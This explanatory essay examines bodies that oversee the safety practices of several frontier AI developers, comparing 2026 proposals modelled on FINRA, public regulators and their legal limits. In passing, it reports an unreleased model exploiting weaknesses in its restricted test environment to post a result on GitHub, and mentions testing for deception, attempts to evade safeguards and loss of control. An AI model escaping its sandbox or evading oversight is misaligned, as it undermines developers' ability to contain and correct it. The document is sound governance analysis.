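# How effective are bodies set above several AI developers to oversee their safety practices?

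## What a coordinating body is and what counts as an effect

A coordinating body is an organisation that sets, checks or enforces safety practices for several competing AI developers without owning or managing any of them. Most of these firms are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind. The body may be a club that the firms founded themselves, a government agency, or something in between.

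The usual argument for a coordinating body is that competition discourages caution. A company that spends longer on safety testing releases later and may lose customers and investors to faster rivals. Thomas (2026) gives two examples in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced on, and OpenAI shortened its testing before release. In principle, a rule that bound every rival would remove the competitive disadvantage of being careful.

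Organisation theorists have studied bodies of this kind as "meta-organizations", a term Ahrne and Brunsson (2005) used in *Organizations and meta-organizations* for organisations whose members are other organisations, such as the European Union and FIFA. Members hand over some power to decide but expect to go on deciding for themselves, a tension that Berkowitz, Brunsson and colleagues (2022) describe as built in in *Meta-Organizations*. The members are also usually much richer than the body, so it depends on them, and it can lose its relevance by expelling a troublesome member. A frontier safety body that expelled Google, for example, would no longer cover a large part of the frontier. Berkowitz and colleagues still suggest that voluntary membership can make joint management quite effective, though they mainly have voluntary associations in mind. The category of coordinating bodies is wider,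 since it also includes government agencies, which have no members, and bodies that firms must join by law.

A firm's own board or safety committee governs only one company, so it is not a coordinating body. It can stop a release more directly than most outsiders can, but it cannot bind rivals, so the competitive pressure does not change. An ordinary trade association covers many firms, but it works mainly as their advocate before lawmakers and the public. A single organisation can both advocate and govern, so what it does to its members matters more than its name. For example, a trade association that makes a safety code a condition of membership has begun to govern.

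### Four powers, and what the firms keep

The weakest power a coordinating body can have is to bring firms together to share research, warnings and methods. A stronger body sets standards, such as which dangers a developer must test for and which incidents it must report. A body with more power checks compliance by inspecting records, running tests or sending in auditors. The strongest power is to impose sanctions, which range from bad publicity through fines and expulsion to a ban on release.

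*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways of making developers comply with standards, which differ mostly in how far up this scale they reach. Under voluntary certification, a third party confirms that a firm meets a standard it chose to accept. A supervisory authority can investigate developers, publish its findings and impose fines. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it deploys a model widely, or perhaps before it trains one.

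A body can have a later power without the earlier ones. An outside testing group may check models without any say over the rules, and a government may block a release without having published a standard. Private bodies have particular trouble with sanctions, because competitors who jointly punish one of their number may break antitrust law. Andrew King, who studies self-regulation, notes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes often get their force from pressure groups or the threat of government regulation.

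Whatever the body does, the firms normally keep the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that allow anyone with a copy to run the model. They normally also control the computing power, hire and pay the staff, set the budgets, and decide when to release models and what outsiders may see. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that a company grants access at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. An independent body without guaranteed access can evaluate only what the firm chooses to show it.

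The boundary can move, since Thomas's own design would let a body require a minimum testing period and a minimum share of revenue for safety, which would limit the firm's control over its schedule and budget. In the United States, the firm already doesn't have full control over the release decision. By mid-July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) described the administration as regularly preventing releases on criteria it had not specified. This makes a coordinating body's effect harder to judge, because a developer that holds back a model after an outside review may be responding to the government and not to the reviewers.

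### Three effects

A coordinating body can change what firms do, where money and expertise go, and who can block a release. Each of these effects needs its own evidence.

| Effect | What would show it | What would not be enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed practices | A developer tests for longer, adds a safeguard, or reports an incident it would have kept quiet about | A developer publishes a policy |
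| Changed resources | Money, skilled staff or computing power move into safety work or to outside examiners | A firm puts a new label on spending it had already planned |
| Changed authority | Someone outside the firm can stop or delay a release, and the firm complies | The body gives advice that the firm is free to ignore |

A body can have one of these effects without the others. Firms may follow a standard because their customers want it, even if the body that wrote it has no authority over them. A veto may change which models firms put forward even if nobody ever uses it. A body can also shift resources in an unhelpful way. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource, and say that this expertise is concentrated in the companies. A new body that recruits from the same small pool might strengthen outside review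 but weaken the companies' safety teams.

None of the three is the same as lower risk. Nguyen and colleagues point out that frontier assessment has no settled science: benchmarks become too easy for newer models, results carry uncertainty that testers do not report, and a certificate describes a system that may change the following month. A developer could meet every standard and still release something dangerous if the standards measured the wrong things. The argument for coordinating bodies therefore depends on showing that they change developers' practices and on the harder-to-test claim that those changes improve safety.

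### Adoption, behaviour and cause

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows how easily one finding can be mistaken for another. After the deadly accident at Bhopal, India, in 1984, the industry drew up health, safety and environmental codes and required members of its trade association to accept them. At first, the programme had no effective outside inspection and no way to punish members who ignored the codes. When King and Michael Lenox studied it in 1999, they found that participating companies performed worse environmentally than non-participants and were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly.

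Every member had adopted the codes, but their behaviour was disappointing. Neither fact establishes what the programme caused. Membership may have let firms do less while appearing responsible. Alternatively, the dirtier firms may have joined because they had the most to gain from a better reputation, and they might have lagged even without the programme. To separate these explanations, we would need to know the counterfactual, which is what the same firms would have done had the body not existed. The industry later added third-party verification and a system of discipline. King reports more favourable results since then, although he is one of the researchers whose criticism helped to prompt the reform.

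Among AI developers, by contrast, safer companies are probably more likely to join. A company that already lets outsiders test its models gives up little by joining a body that requires such tests, and it benefits if its rivals have to allow them too. A company that does little testing has reason to stay out. A comparison of members with non-members would then show that members are safer, but the same gap would have existed before the body opened.

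Comparing each firm with its own past removes some of this bias, but it doesn't account for firms that join because they were about to improve anyway, or for a scandal or new law that pushes every firm at once. Non-members may also copy members, which makes a real effect look smaller than it is. Compulsory membership ends the self-selection but leaves no non-members to compare against. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, too few for most statistical methods. The most persuasive evidence will probably come from specific cases, such as a firm postponing a scheduled release, with records that tie the delay to the body's finding.

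The published record also has a selection problem. OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) draws on 23 case studies from consumer markets, and it acknowledges that these leave out areas where self-regulation has not worked and that most have not been independently evaluated. Counting the successes among them therefore doesn't show how often self-regulation succeeds.

### Self-regulatory organizations and capture

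Many of the 2026 proposals for AI borrow from finance, where the standard institution is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for the firms in an industry and is funded by their fees. Skiles, in *Self-Regulation in Financial Markets*, found no internationally agreed definition of an SRO. For AI, the most important distinction is between an SRO that answers to a government supervisor and a voluntary body, which firms can decline to join and can leave without legal penalty.

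AI proposals most often cite as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas distinguishes a supervised SRO by its statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A brokerage must belong to FINRA to trade securities. FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC has final authority over them. Minor changes take effect on publication, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Major revisions first need public comment and approval, which often takes a few months. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

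A voluntary body has none of this backing. Firms that stay out, which the OECD calls free-riders, avoid the costs and may still benefit if the scheme persuades the government not to regulate. The body may have to weaken its rules to keep its members. *Self-regulating industry behavior* (1992), an article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, names free-riding and antitrust law as the two main obstacles to self-regulation across an industry. A statute can deal with both by making membership a condition of doing business and letting rivals agree on standards of conduct without antitrust liability.

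Voluntary restraint works in some places. King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who agreed to lower catch limits and ended up with higher profits and a healthier fishery. Each of them earned more by fishing less, but it is not obvious that an AI developer earns more by testing for longer, at least while its rivals don't test for longer too.

Compulsion does not solve the problem of capture, where a body serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. One form of capture is leniency. The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release*, a consultation on the future of SROs, listed inherent conflicts of interest among its concerns. *Self-Regulation Revisited*, by the law firm WilmerHale, explains one of these conflicts. As brokerages merged, SROs came to rely on fewer members for most of their funding, and might hesitate to discipline those members. An AI body with a dozen members would have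 that problem from the start. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated.

Capture can also mean strict rules that happen to suit the incumbents. Axios reports that critics fear OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would find a complex certification process far easier than start-ups and open-source developers would, because they already have the lawyers and security teams for it. Thomas thinks the danger is modest, because a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing power and compliance adds little to that. This is a fair answer for frontier companies, but a weaker one for smaller developers whom a loosely written rule might catch. Thomas also argues that a supervisor can watch a dozen firms more closely than FINRA can watch more than 3,000, which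 seems right if the supervisor is willing to act.

### From the forum of 2023 to the plan of 2026

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, on 26 July 2023. CNN (2023) reported it as one of several voluntary measures ahead of expected legislation. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, wrote in the same year that industry self-regulation was an important first step but unlikely to give enough protection without government intervention. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Thomas proposed in April 2026 that Congress turn the Forum into a supervised self-regulatory organization, and on 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a standards body modeled on FINRA. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog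 to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator, but a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced the three companies' plan on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that FINRA was again the model, but that the companies had not set out the body's enforcement powers. It would start as a voluntary body, since it would have no statute or supervisor.

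## Proposals for an industry-funded body under government supervision

The main proposals in the months before September 2026 all included a government supervisor, unlike the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned that month. Thomas sketched a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) for AI in April. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) took up the idea under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* described a Frontier AI Standards Body on 14 July. Two weeks later, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) expanded the April sketch into a full design. Only this design is detailed enough to follow a dispute from the first test to the last appeal.

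In every proposal, industry funds a private body that sets safety standards, and a federal agency oversees it. The table compares the proposals' other features. Hassabis's preference for a mostly independent board comes from an interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*.

| | Google (June) | Hassabis (July) | Thomas (July) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
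| Membership threshold | 10^26 training operations, until a test of dangerous capabilities replaces it | Scores on benchmarks that the body chooses | 10^26 training operations, until the supervisor replaces it with a capability test |
| Board | Independent directors and industry representatives, in unstated proportions | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source seats | Independent governors outnumber elected industry governors by two or three |
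| Funding | Industry | Mostly industry | Levy on computing providers |
| Rule-making | The body writes rules and an agency can veto them | The body writes test protocols and revises them perhaps every quarter | The body drafts; the supervisor approves, and can demand a rule or write one |
| Access | Auditors read a fixed set of documents | The body tests models up to 30 days before release | Staff audit the whole life of a model, including models for internal use |
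| Sanctions | None named | Eventually, no US release without a pass | Extra tests and monitoring from the body; suspension and large fines mainly from the supervisor |
| Foreign models | Governments recognise each other's approvals | Same rules for all | Same rules, but no vote for foreign developers |

Google's proposal would require the least of developers, at least initially. Each company would publish its own safety framework, and an outside auditor would check once a year whether the company had followed it. The auditor would read standard documents such as model cards, which summarise a model's abilities and test results. The company could respond to any problems before the report became final and went confidentially to the FARO. A developer with a weak framework could therefore pass easily, and the public might never hear about a developer that failed. Google wants audits against common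 standards once those exist. But Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, called the audits voluntary when he introduced the proposal in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, so even the early ones might not be binding.

### Who belongs, and who draws the line

The threshold of 10^26 is the number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach it. Thomas says only a handful of models on the market exceed this threshold. Few people think it is a good measure of danger. Google calls such counts both too broad and too narrow, and wants a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

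The proposals differ more on who should draw the line. Hassabis would leave it to the body, and Google to either the body or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Thomas would have the supervisor draw it, because the line determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, and existing members would want to draw it to suit themselves. Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy calls for the same in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Thomas and Hoefer are probably right, because a benchmark is easy to adjust and few outsiders would notice if a revision left out one company's next model.

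Hassabis hopes that companies will want to be classed as "frontier" developers, and told Axios that the status would be a kind of prestige. Prestige may attract a laboratory that wants recognition, but it is a weak reason to join for one that already has customers and mainly fears delay.

Foreign developers are harder to regulate. Thomas would require them to follow the rules but give them no vote or board seat, partly because their staff could not get the security clearances that sensitive testing requires. The law would forbid cloud companies, resellers and other deployers from offering a foreign model until the body had certified the US version. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, need a different arrangement because the developer has no incentive to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a register of models that had been tested at public expense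 and cleared, and any company deploying one would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

Thomas accepts that a determined individual would get around these measures, but replies that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. This is less reassuring for the dangers the body is supposed to address, since a person who wants help with a biological weapon would be determined enough to download an unregistered model. Kahn (2026) adds in *A FINRA for AI* that a government could build a dangerous model for its own military without needing access to the US market.

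### One model, from threshold to federal court

Under Thomas's July design, a US company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations must follow the body's rules. If the company had set up a separate firm to stay below the threshold, the government could still have designated that firm. The body's enforcement staff can audit how the company chose its training data and trained the model. The design also covers models used only inside the company, so the company's own engineers cannot start using the model until it passes a set of safety evaluations.

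The model then scores above the limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In an example from Thomas's April article, a developer whose model scores this high must submit the results of further specified tests, and inadequate results lead to more safeguards or a blocked release. The company contests the finding, saying that the test rewarded textbook knowledge.

The dispute first goes to a settlement process meant to fix the problem rather than punish the company. The company might agree to filter certain biology questions, repeat the tests, and accept closer monitoring after release. Thomas expects formal adjudication only in rare cases where the two sides can't agree. The body then issues a decision, which the company can appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and finally to a federal court.

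If the company simply releases the model, it faces sanctions from both the body and its government supervisor. In April Thomas imagined the body suspending the model and imposing fines itself. By July he expected it to focus on examinations and lighter measures, while the supervisor handled suspensions and substantial fines. Both would be able to enforce the rules, so the body would know that the supervisor could step in if the body did nothing.

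Thomas does not say whether the company may release the model while its appeal is pending. If the company has to wait and the appeal takes a year, the first decision is final in practice, because newer models will have surpassed the one under appeal. If the company can release it at once, the model may cause harm before the appeal is decided.

### How the supervisor gets a rule written

Thomas thinks that, without pressure, the best strategy for a body in which industry has a large say would be to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. His remedy combines powers that two existing agencies hold separately. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's reliability organization to propose a standard on a particular matter, but it cannot penalise an inadequate response. The SEC can add to or delete the rules of the self-regulatory organizations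 it supervises.

If developers began to let models run experiments unattended for days and no rule covered the practice, the supervisor would ask the body to draft one, and the public could comment on the request. The supervisor would approve an adequate draft that arrived by the deadline set in the statute. If the body missed the deadline or sent back a draft without substance, the supervisor could put its own rule into force. It would have to give reasons, stay within the subjects listed in the statute, and defend the rule in court if someone challenged it. These limits are meant to keep a politically motivated supervisor from using safety as a pretext for regulating something else.

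The arrangement depends on the companies believing that the supervisor would act. Thomas would build the supervisor around CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. Even if the supervisor lacked expertise, the threat of government rules might still motivate the companies to write their own, because a clumsy rule could burden them more than a careful one. The greater danger is a supervisor that is unwilling to make rules at all.

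Government approval also takes time. In April Thomas wanted minor changes, including updates to testing benchmarks, to take effect immediately, as they do at FINRA. In July he wrote that the Constitution requires the supervisor to approve all new rules. If a new benchmark counts as a new rule, the body would lose some of the speed that is meant to justify creating it, and Hassabis's quarterly updates would be harder to manage. A statute could help by having the supervisor approve a general testing method once and letting the body change the test questions without further approval.

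### A board that the president cannot dismiss

Thomas relies on the private body's board for independence, rather than on its government supervisor, because the president can now remove the heads of regulatory agencies at will. Totenberg (2026) reported in *Supreme Court takes sledgehammer to much of federal government's regulatory structure* that on 29 June 2026 the Court struck down most of the legal limits protecting these agencies' independence. Under Thomas's proposal, the board's governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

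Thomas's April proposal gave each member company a board seat. In July he replaced these with industry governors whom the members elect together, so no company was guaranteed a seat, although he accepted that the founders might each need one for a transitional period. He wants most governors to be independent. FINRA, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. He also disagrees with Hassabis about whom to choose. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Thomas would look for judgment and experience of adversarial oversight, and suggests that an activist investor is closer to the right profile than an eminent academic.

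A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose new independent governors, each of whom would need the support of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent governors. Thomas wants this rule to select people whom industry respects, but it also lets the companies block any candidate they expect to be difficult. Over several rounds of appointments, this could produce a formally independent board that tends to go along with the companies. The supervisor could veto a candidate but could not override the governors' rejection of one. Requiring only a simple majority of the whole board would be safer.

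### Moving money and authority

Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year. Hiring 200 of them would cost $200 million, the amount a 0.1% levy on $200 billion of computing spending would raise. In April he planned to charge AI companies directly, but the July design charges providers of computing power instead. They would pass the cost on to all their customers, including companies that run foreign and open-weight models on US infrastructure. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates for the levy.

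Unlike voluntary donations, a levy on computing power would keep funding the body after an unwelcome finding, and a single developer could not threaten to withdraw its share. Frontier developers would still bear much of the cost, since they are among the largest buyers of computing power. The levy would have to cover the computing power that a company like Google supplies to itself, or some of the largest users would pay less than their rivals.

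The design also shifts authority through safety officers, whom each developer would appoint from its own staff. The officers would form a standing committee across companies, with direct access to the outside body's board. Thomas bases this on a committee of technical experts in the electricity industry. He suggests that officers who sign off on safety evaluations could need a licence from the body. The licence would make them personally accountable and would stay with them if they changed employer.

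An engineer who tells her managers that a model isn't ready can currently be overruled, and she has little to show for her objection if she leaves. A licensed officer would risk her professional standing by signing a false statement, and she could report her concern to people outside the company. Thomas does not settle the details that would determine how much authority she gained. The licence would change little if the company could ask a more accommodating colleague to sign. The officer would also still depend on the company for her salary and, very likely, for shares whose value rises with a successful release.

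### Thirty days, then a compulsory test

Hassabis focuses more on the tests than on institutions. Developers would at first share frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. Developers would advise on the first tests, but the body would later write its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass.

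Hassabis's wording, "up to 30 days", sets a maximum, so a company could hand over a model two days before launch and still be taking part. Kahn describes the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger commitment. The review also comes too late for some risks. Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its restricted test environment so that it could post a result on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. A review tied to release would not have covered that model while it was in use inside the company, but Thomas's requirement to test models before internal use would have.

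Hassabis says the government could quickly make the tests compulsory once they had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and scientific director of the safety research organisation LawZero, criticised the voluntary start. Kahn reports that he understood the pragmatic case for it but said "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Without one, companies that dislike the tests can always argue that the tests need more work. Thomas suggests that federal agencies could put some pressure on developers before Congress acts by buying only from those that follow approved standards.

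Hassabis's boldest idea is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. This would be a much greater power than pre-release testing, which shows what a finished model can do. A slowdown requires someone to know what each company is training and how much computing power it is using. Hassabis gives the idea half a sentence and names no trigger for the slowdown, no way to check it and no penalty for a company that keeps going. A foreign developer could also stay out of the US market and keep training.

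### Capture with a handful of members

Hoefer supports a FINRA for AI but worries that a body with so few members could be captured by them. He wants someone other than the members to set the membership threshold, and he wants the law to expire after five years unless the body can show that it has improved security without becoming a cartel. An expiry date would force Congress to look at the evidence. It would also give the companies an opportunity to lobby for weaker terms, and the body would cease to exist if Congress couldn't agree on a renewal.

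Thomas's more interesting reply is that members will want the body to scrutinise their rivals. Any rule burdens some companies more than others, so at least one company should benefit from its enforcement. This seems plausible for a rule about published weights, for example, which would hurt some developers and leave others unaffected. The argument is weaker for a long minimum testing period, which all of them would dislike. In that case they would gain more by agreeing to be lenient with one another, and a dozen companies can agree on this more easily than FINRA's thousands of members could. The independent governors would have to resist such an agreement, so the industry's veto over their appointment is a serious flaw.

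Even a formal majority of public members may not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describe a worry about FINRA that they call "composition drift": the public members' interests change over time, and the board's attention moves away from the public's priorities. They therefore look for safeguards outside the board.

### Five open questions and a separation of functions

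Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could be a reasonable answer, but they consider choosing the form easier than resolving the five questions that remain: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

Finance offers the least guidance on national security, because examining a brokerage does not produce state secrets, while a test showing how a model can break into a power grid might. A body that saw every company's models before release would also become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Google and Thomas both expect some staff to hold security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues also want further arrangements in place before the first secret finding. They would publish overall ratings, give detailed findings to the company in confidence, and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with clearances would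 pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests.

They doubt that allied governments would accept an American body funded by American companies as a legitimate judge of international standards, so they would reserve seats on it for allies and public-interest groups. Thomas would exclude foreign companies from rule-making. That would still allow seats for foreign governments, but he does not propose any, and doing so would make his hope for eventual mutual recognition more realistic.

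To secure access, they would have each company commit both funding and access to its models in the same multiyear agreement, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. The agreement would have to cover models that the company uses only internally. Such an agreement matters most in Hassabis's voluntary stage, when the body would have no legal right to see anything. On measurement, they would certify a company's processes and continuing monitoring instead of individual models. Google's procedural audits fit this advice better than Hassabis's pass-or-fail test, although an auditor who reads only standard documents cannot learn much about how a process works.

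The largest change they propose is to split the body into three. One organisation would define what "safe" and "tested" mean, using no industry money. AI companies would pay for testing tools that all evaluators could share, perhaps through the engineering body MLCommons. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations, for example the research organisation RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

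Thomas separates the staff who design tests from those who enforce the rules, but keeps both in one organisation funded by one levy. The split that Nguyen and colleagues propose would protect the standards better, since a company could not influence them through its funding, but they do not say where the neutral money would come from. Congress is the obvious source, but Thomas avoids it because its appropriations are unstable. A compulsory levy at a fixed rate may be a tolerable compromise, because the companies cannot decide whether to pay it, even though the money still comes from industry.

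### Whether the financial model can be copied

Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, accepts that private experts may be better placed than the government to evaluate AI. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he calls this a serious but incomplete argument for delegation. In an August post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he writes that securities self-regulatory organisations began with wide discretion in the 1930s, and that the SEC took increasing control of their rules and decisions over the following decades. He expects the same of an AI body, because a private organisation that can keep a product worth billions off the market will attract demands for close supervision. Without enough supervision, such a body exercises public power without accountability, but adequate supervision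 brings the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid.

Thomas could reply that his proposal starts with the close supervision that finance ended up with. The government supervisor could approve, edit and enforce rules from the first day, so there is less room for drift. He concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, such as high salaries and industry funding, but says it never does in practice. If he is right, a closely supervised body would still be better staffed than an agency even after losing much of its speed, and the case for it would then rest more on money and expertise than on speed.

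Frazier would divide the work among several specialised bodies, which he calls mini-FINRAs. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set the capability thresholds and a minimum standard for all of them. Evaluators could compete to develop better tests, and each agency would supervise a field it already knows. He recognises that companies might look for the most lenient body, and relies on the common minimum standard to prevent this.

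The proposal suits narrow products better than frontier models. A general-purpose model can write malicious code and answer questions about viruses, so its developer would have to answer to several bodies for one release. There is also no obvious agency to handle a model that evades its developer's control. Qualified testers are scarce, which is another reason not to divide them among several organisations.

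### The constitutional limit

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps control of it. Recent cases about horse racing have tested how much control is enough. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write and enforce rules for the sport under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). According to *Off to the Races*, an account of the litigation by the law firm FBT Gibbons, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little say over the rules. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules, as the SEC can change FINRA's. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rule-making system have upheld it.

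The courts disagree about enforcement. The Sixth Circuit ruled in December 2025 that the FTC also has the final say over the main enforcement provisions, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its contrary decision. It asked whether the private organisation is "subordinate" to the agency (quoted in TDN's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reverses District Court Decision on HISA*). It found that the authority could investigate, search and fine people without the FTC's agreement, and that reviewing a penalty afterwards did not count as control. Oklahoma has asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's ruling, and the other parties had until 28 August to respond, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026).

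The Fifth Circuit distinguished FINRA from the racing authority because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, cancel its registration and remove its directors. Thomas's supervisor could enforce the rules and sanction the body, but only the board could remove governors, to protect the body from the president. This independence could make a court less willing to call the body subordinate. Thomas might have to let the supervisor remove a governor for serious misconduct, with a court checking that the reason was genuine.

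Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, raises a different constitutional objection on behalf of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets. He relies on the Appointments Clause, which governs how officials with real executive power are appointed. FINRA's leaders examine firms and enforce federal law without such an appointment, so Morgan considers both FINRA and any copy of it unconstitutional. A federal district judge rejected this argument in April 2026 in a case brought by a brokerage, Alpine Securities, and held that FINRA is a private entity, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports. Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. The ruling helps Thomas only in part, because a body exempt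 from the Appointments Clause as a private entity must still satisfy the nondelegation doctrine.

In an earlier ruling in the Alpine case, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Waiting for that review keeps a brokerage in business a little longer, but a similar wait could allow a dangerous model to be released before the agency had decided whether that was safe. Frazier suggests fixed deadlines for the agency's review, and a statute specifying in advance whether a company may release a model with interim safeguards during an appeal. He would leave any decision to suspend a model with a federal agency, or delay the decision's effect until an agency had promptly reviewed it.

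A voluntary body that only tests models and publishes guidance raises far fewer of these problems, so Hassabis could begin his first stage without resolving them. They return once models must pass the body's tests before release. The safest legal course is then for the private body to test the model and for the government supervisor to sign any order blocking its release. This leaves the final decision with an agency whose head the president can dismiss.

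## Proposals for regulators, licensed private verifiers, insurers and stock exchanges

If a government agency has to sign the order that blocks a release, it could also write the standards and run the tests, with no industry-funded body in between. Several proposals from 2026 would give an agency this work. Others would give it to competing private bodies, an insurer, a stock exchange or an international organisation.

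### A regulator that sets the minimum

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is the most detailed of the designs for a public regulator. The regulator would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would write and publish its own safety framework. The regulator would set a federal minimum for these frameworks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; cyberattacks; automated AI research; manipulation; and loss of control. ARI accepts that the companies have the deepest expertise and would let them advise on the minimum, but not write it.

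Each review could raise the level of safety required but never lower it. If one developer showed that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of every developer at the next review. A careful company would welcome this because its rivals would have to bear the same cost, but a less careful one might keep quiet about safeguards it didn't want to be required to maintain.

Under ARI's proposal, government examiners would do the checking from the start. Some would test models, while a standing team inspected each company's practices, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. They would check both whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. Google's early audits would check only the first. ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers help check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only in areas where the regulator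 had certified that there were enough verifiers. At first the developer would choose a verifier to work alongside the government. Later two verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. Developers would pay the verifiers' fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer.

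Senior officials could order an immediate halt to training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI expects such orders to be rare, because each framework would already state when the developer must stop. If a developer and its examiners disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would halt until they resolved the disagreement. Thomas left open how to handle such disputes in his design for a supervised SRO. ARI's rule is safer, but it gives examiners a lot of leverage over a company that is losing money every week of the halt.

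The developer would keep its staff, budget and choice of what to build, as long as it met the minimum. It would also have to tell the government confidentially every quarter how much of its AI research was done by AI systems, and report any major change within four business days. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### A regulator that can only advise

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) also calls for a strong public institution. OpenAI argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, and that they need reliable information to do so. The proposal would make CAISI, the government's testing centre, permanent and let it hire quickly at competitive pay. Once CAISI had the capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. Independent auditors would check each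 large developer every year, and assessors certified by CAISI would track progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

CAISI's task would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments". Suppose it found that a new model gave useful help with growing a dangerous virus and recommended a filter. The developer could release the model without the filter, provided it published the finding and its own response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result.

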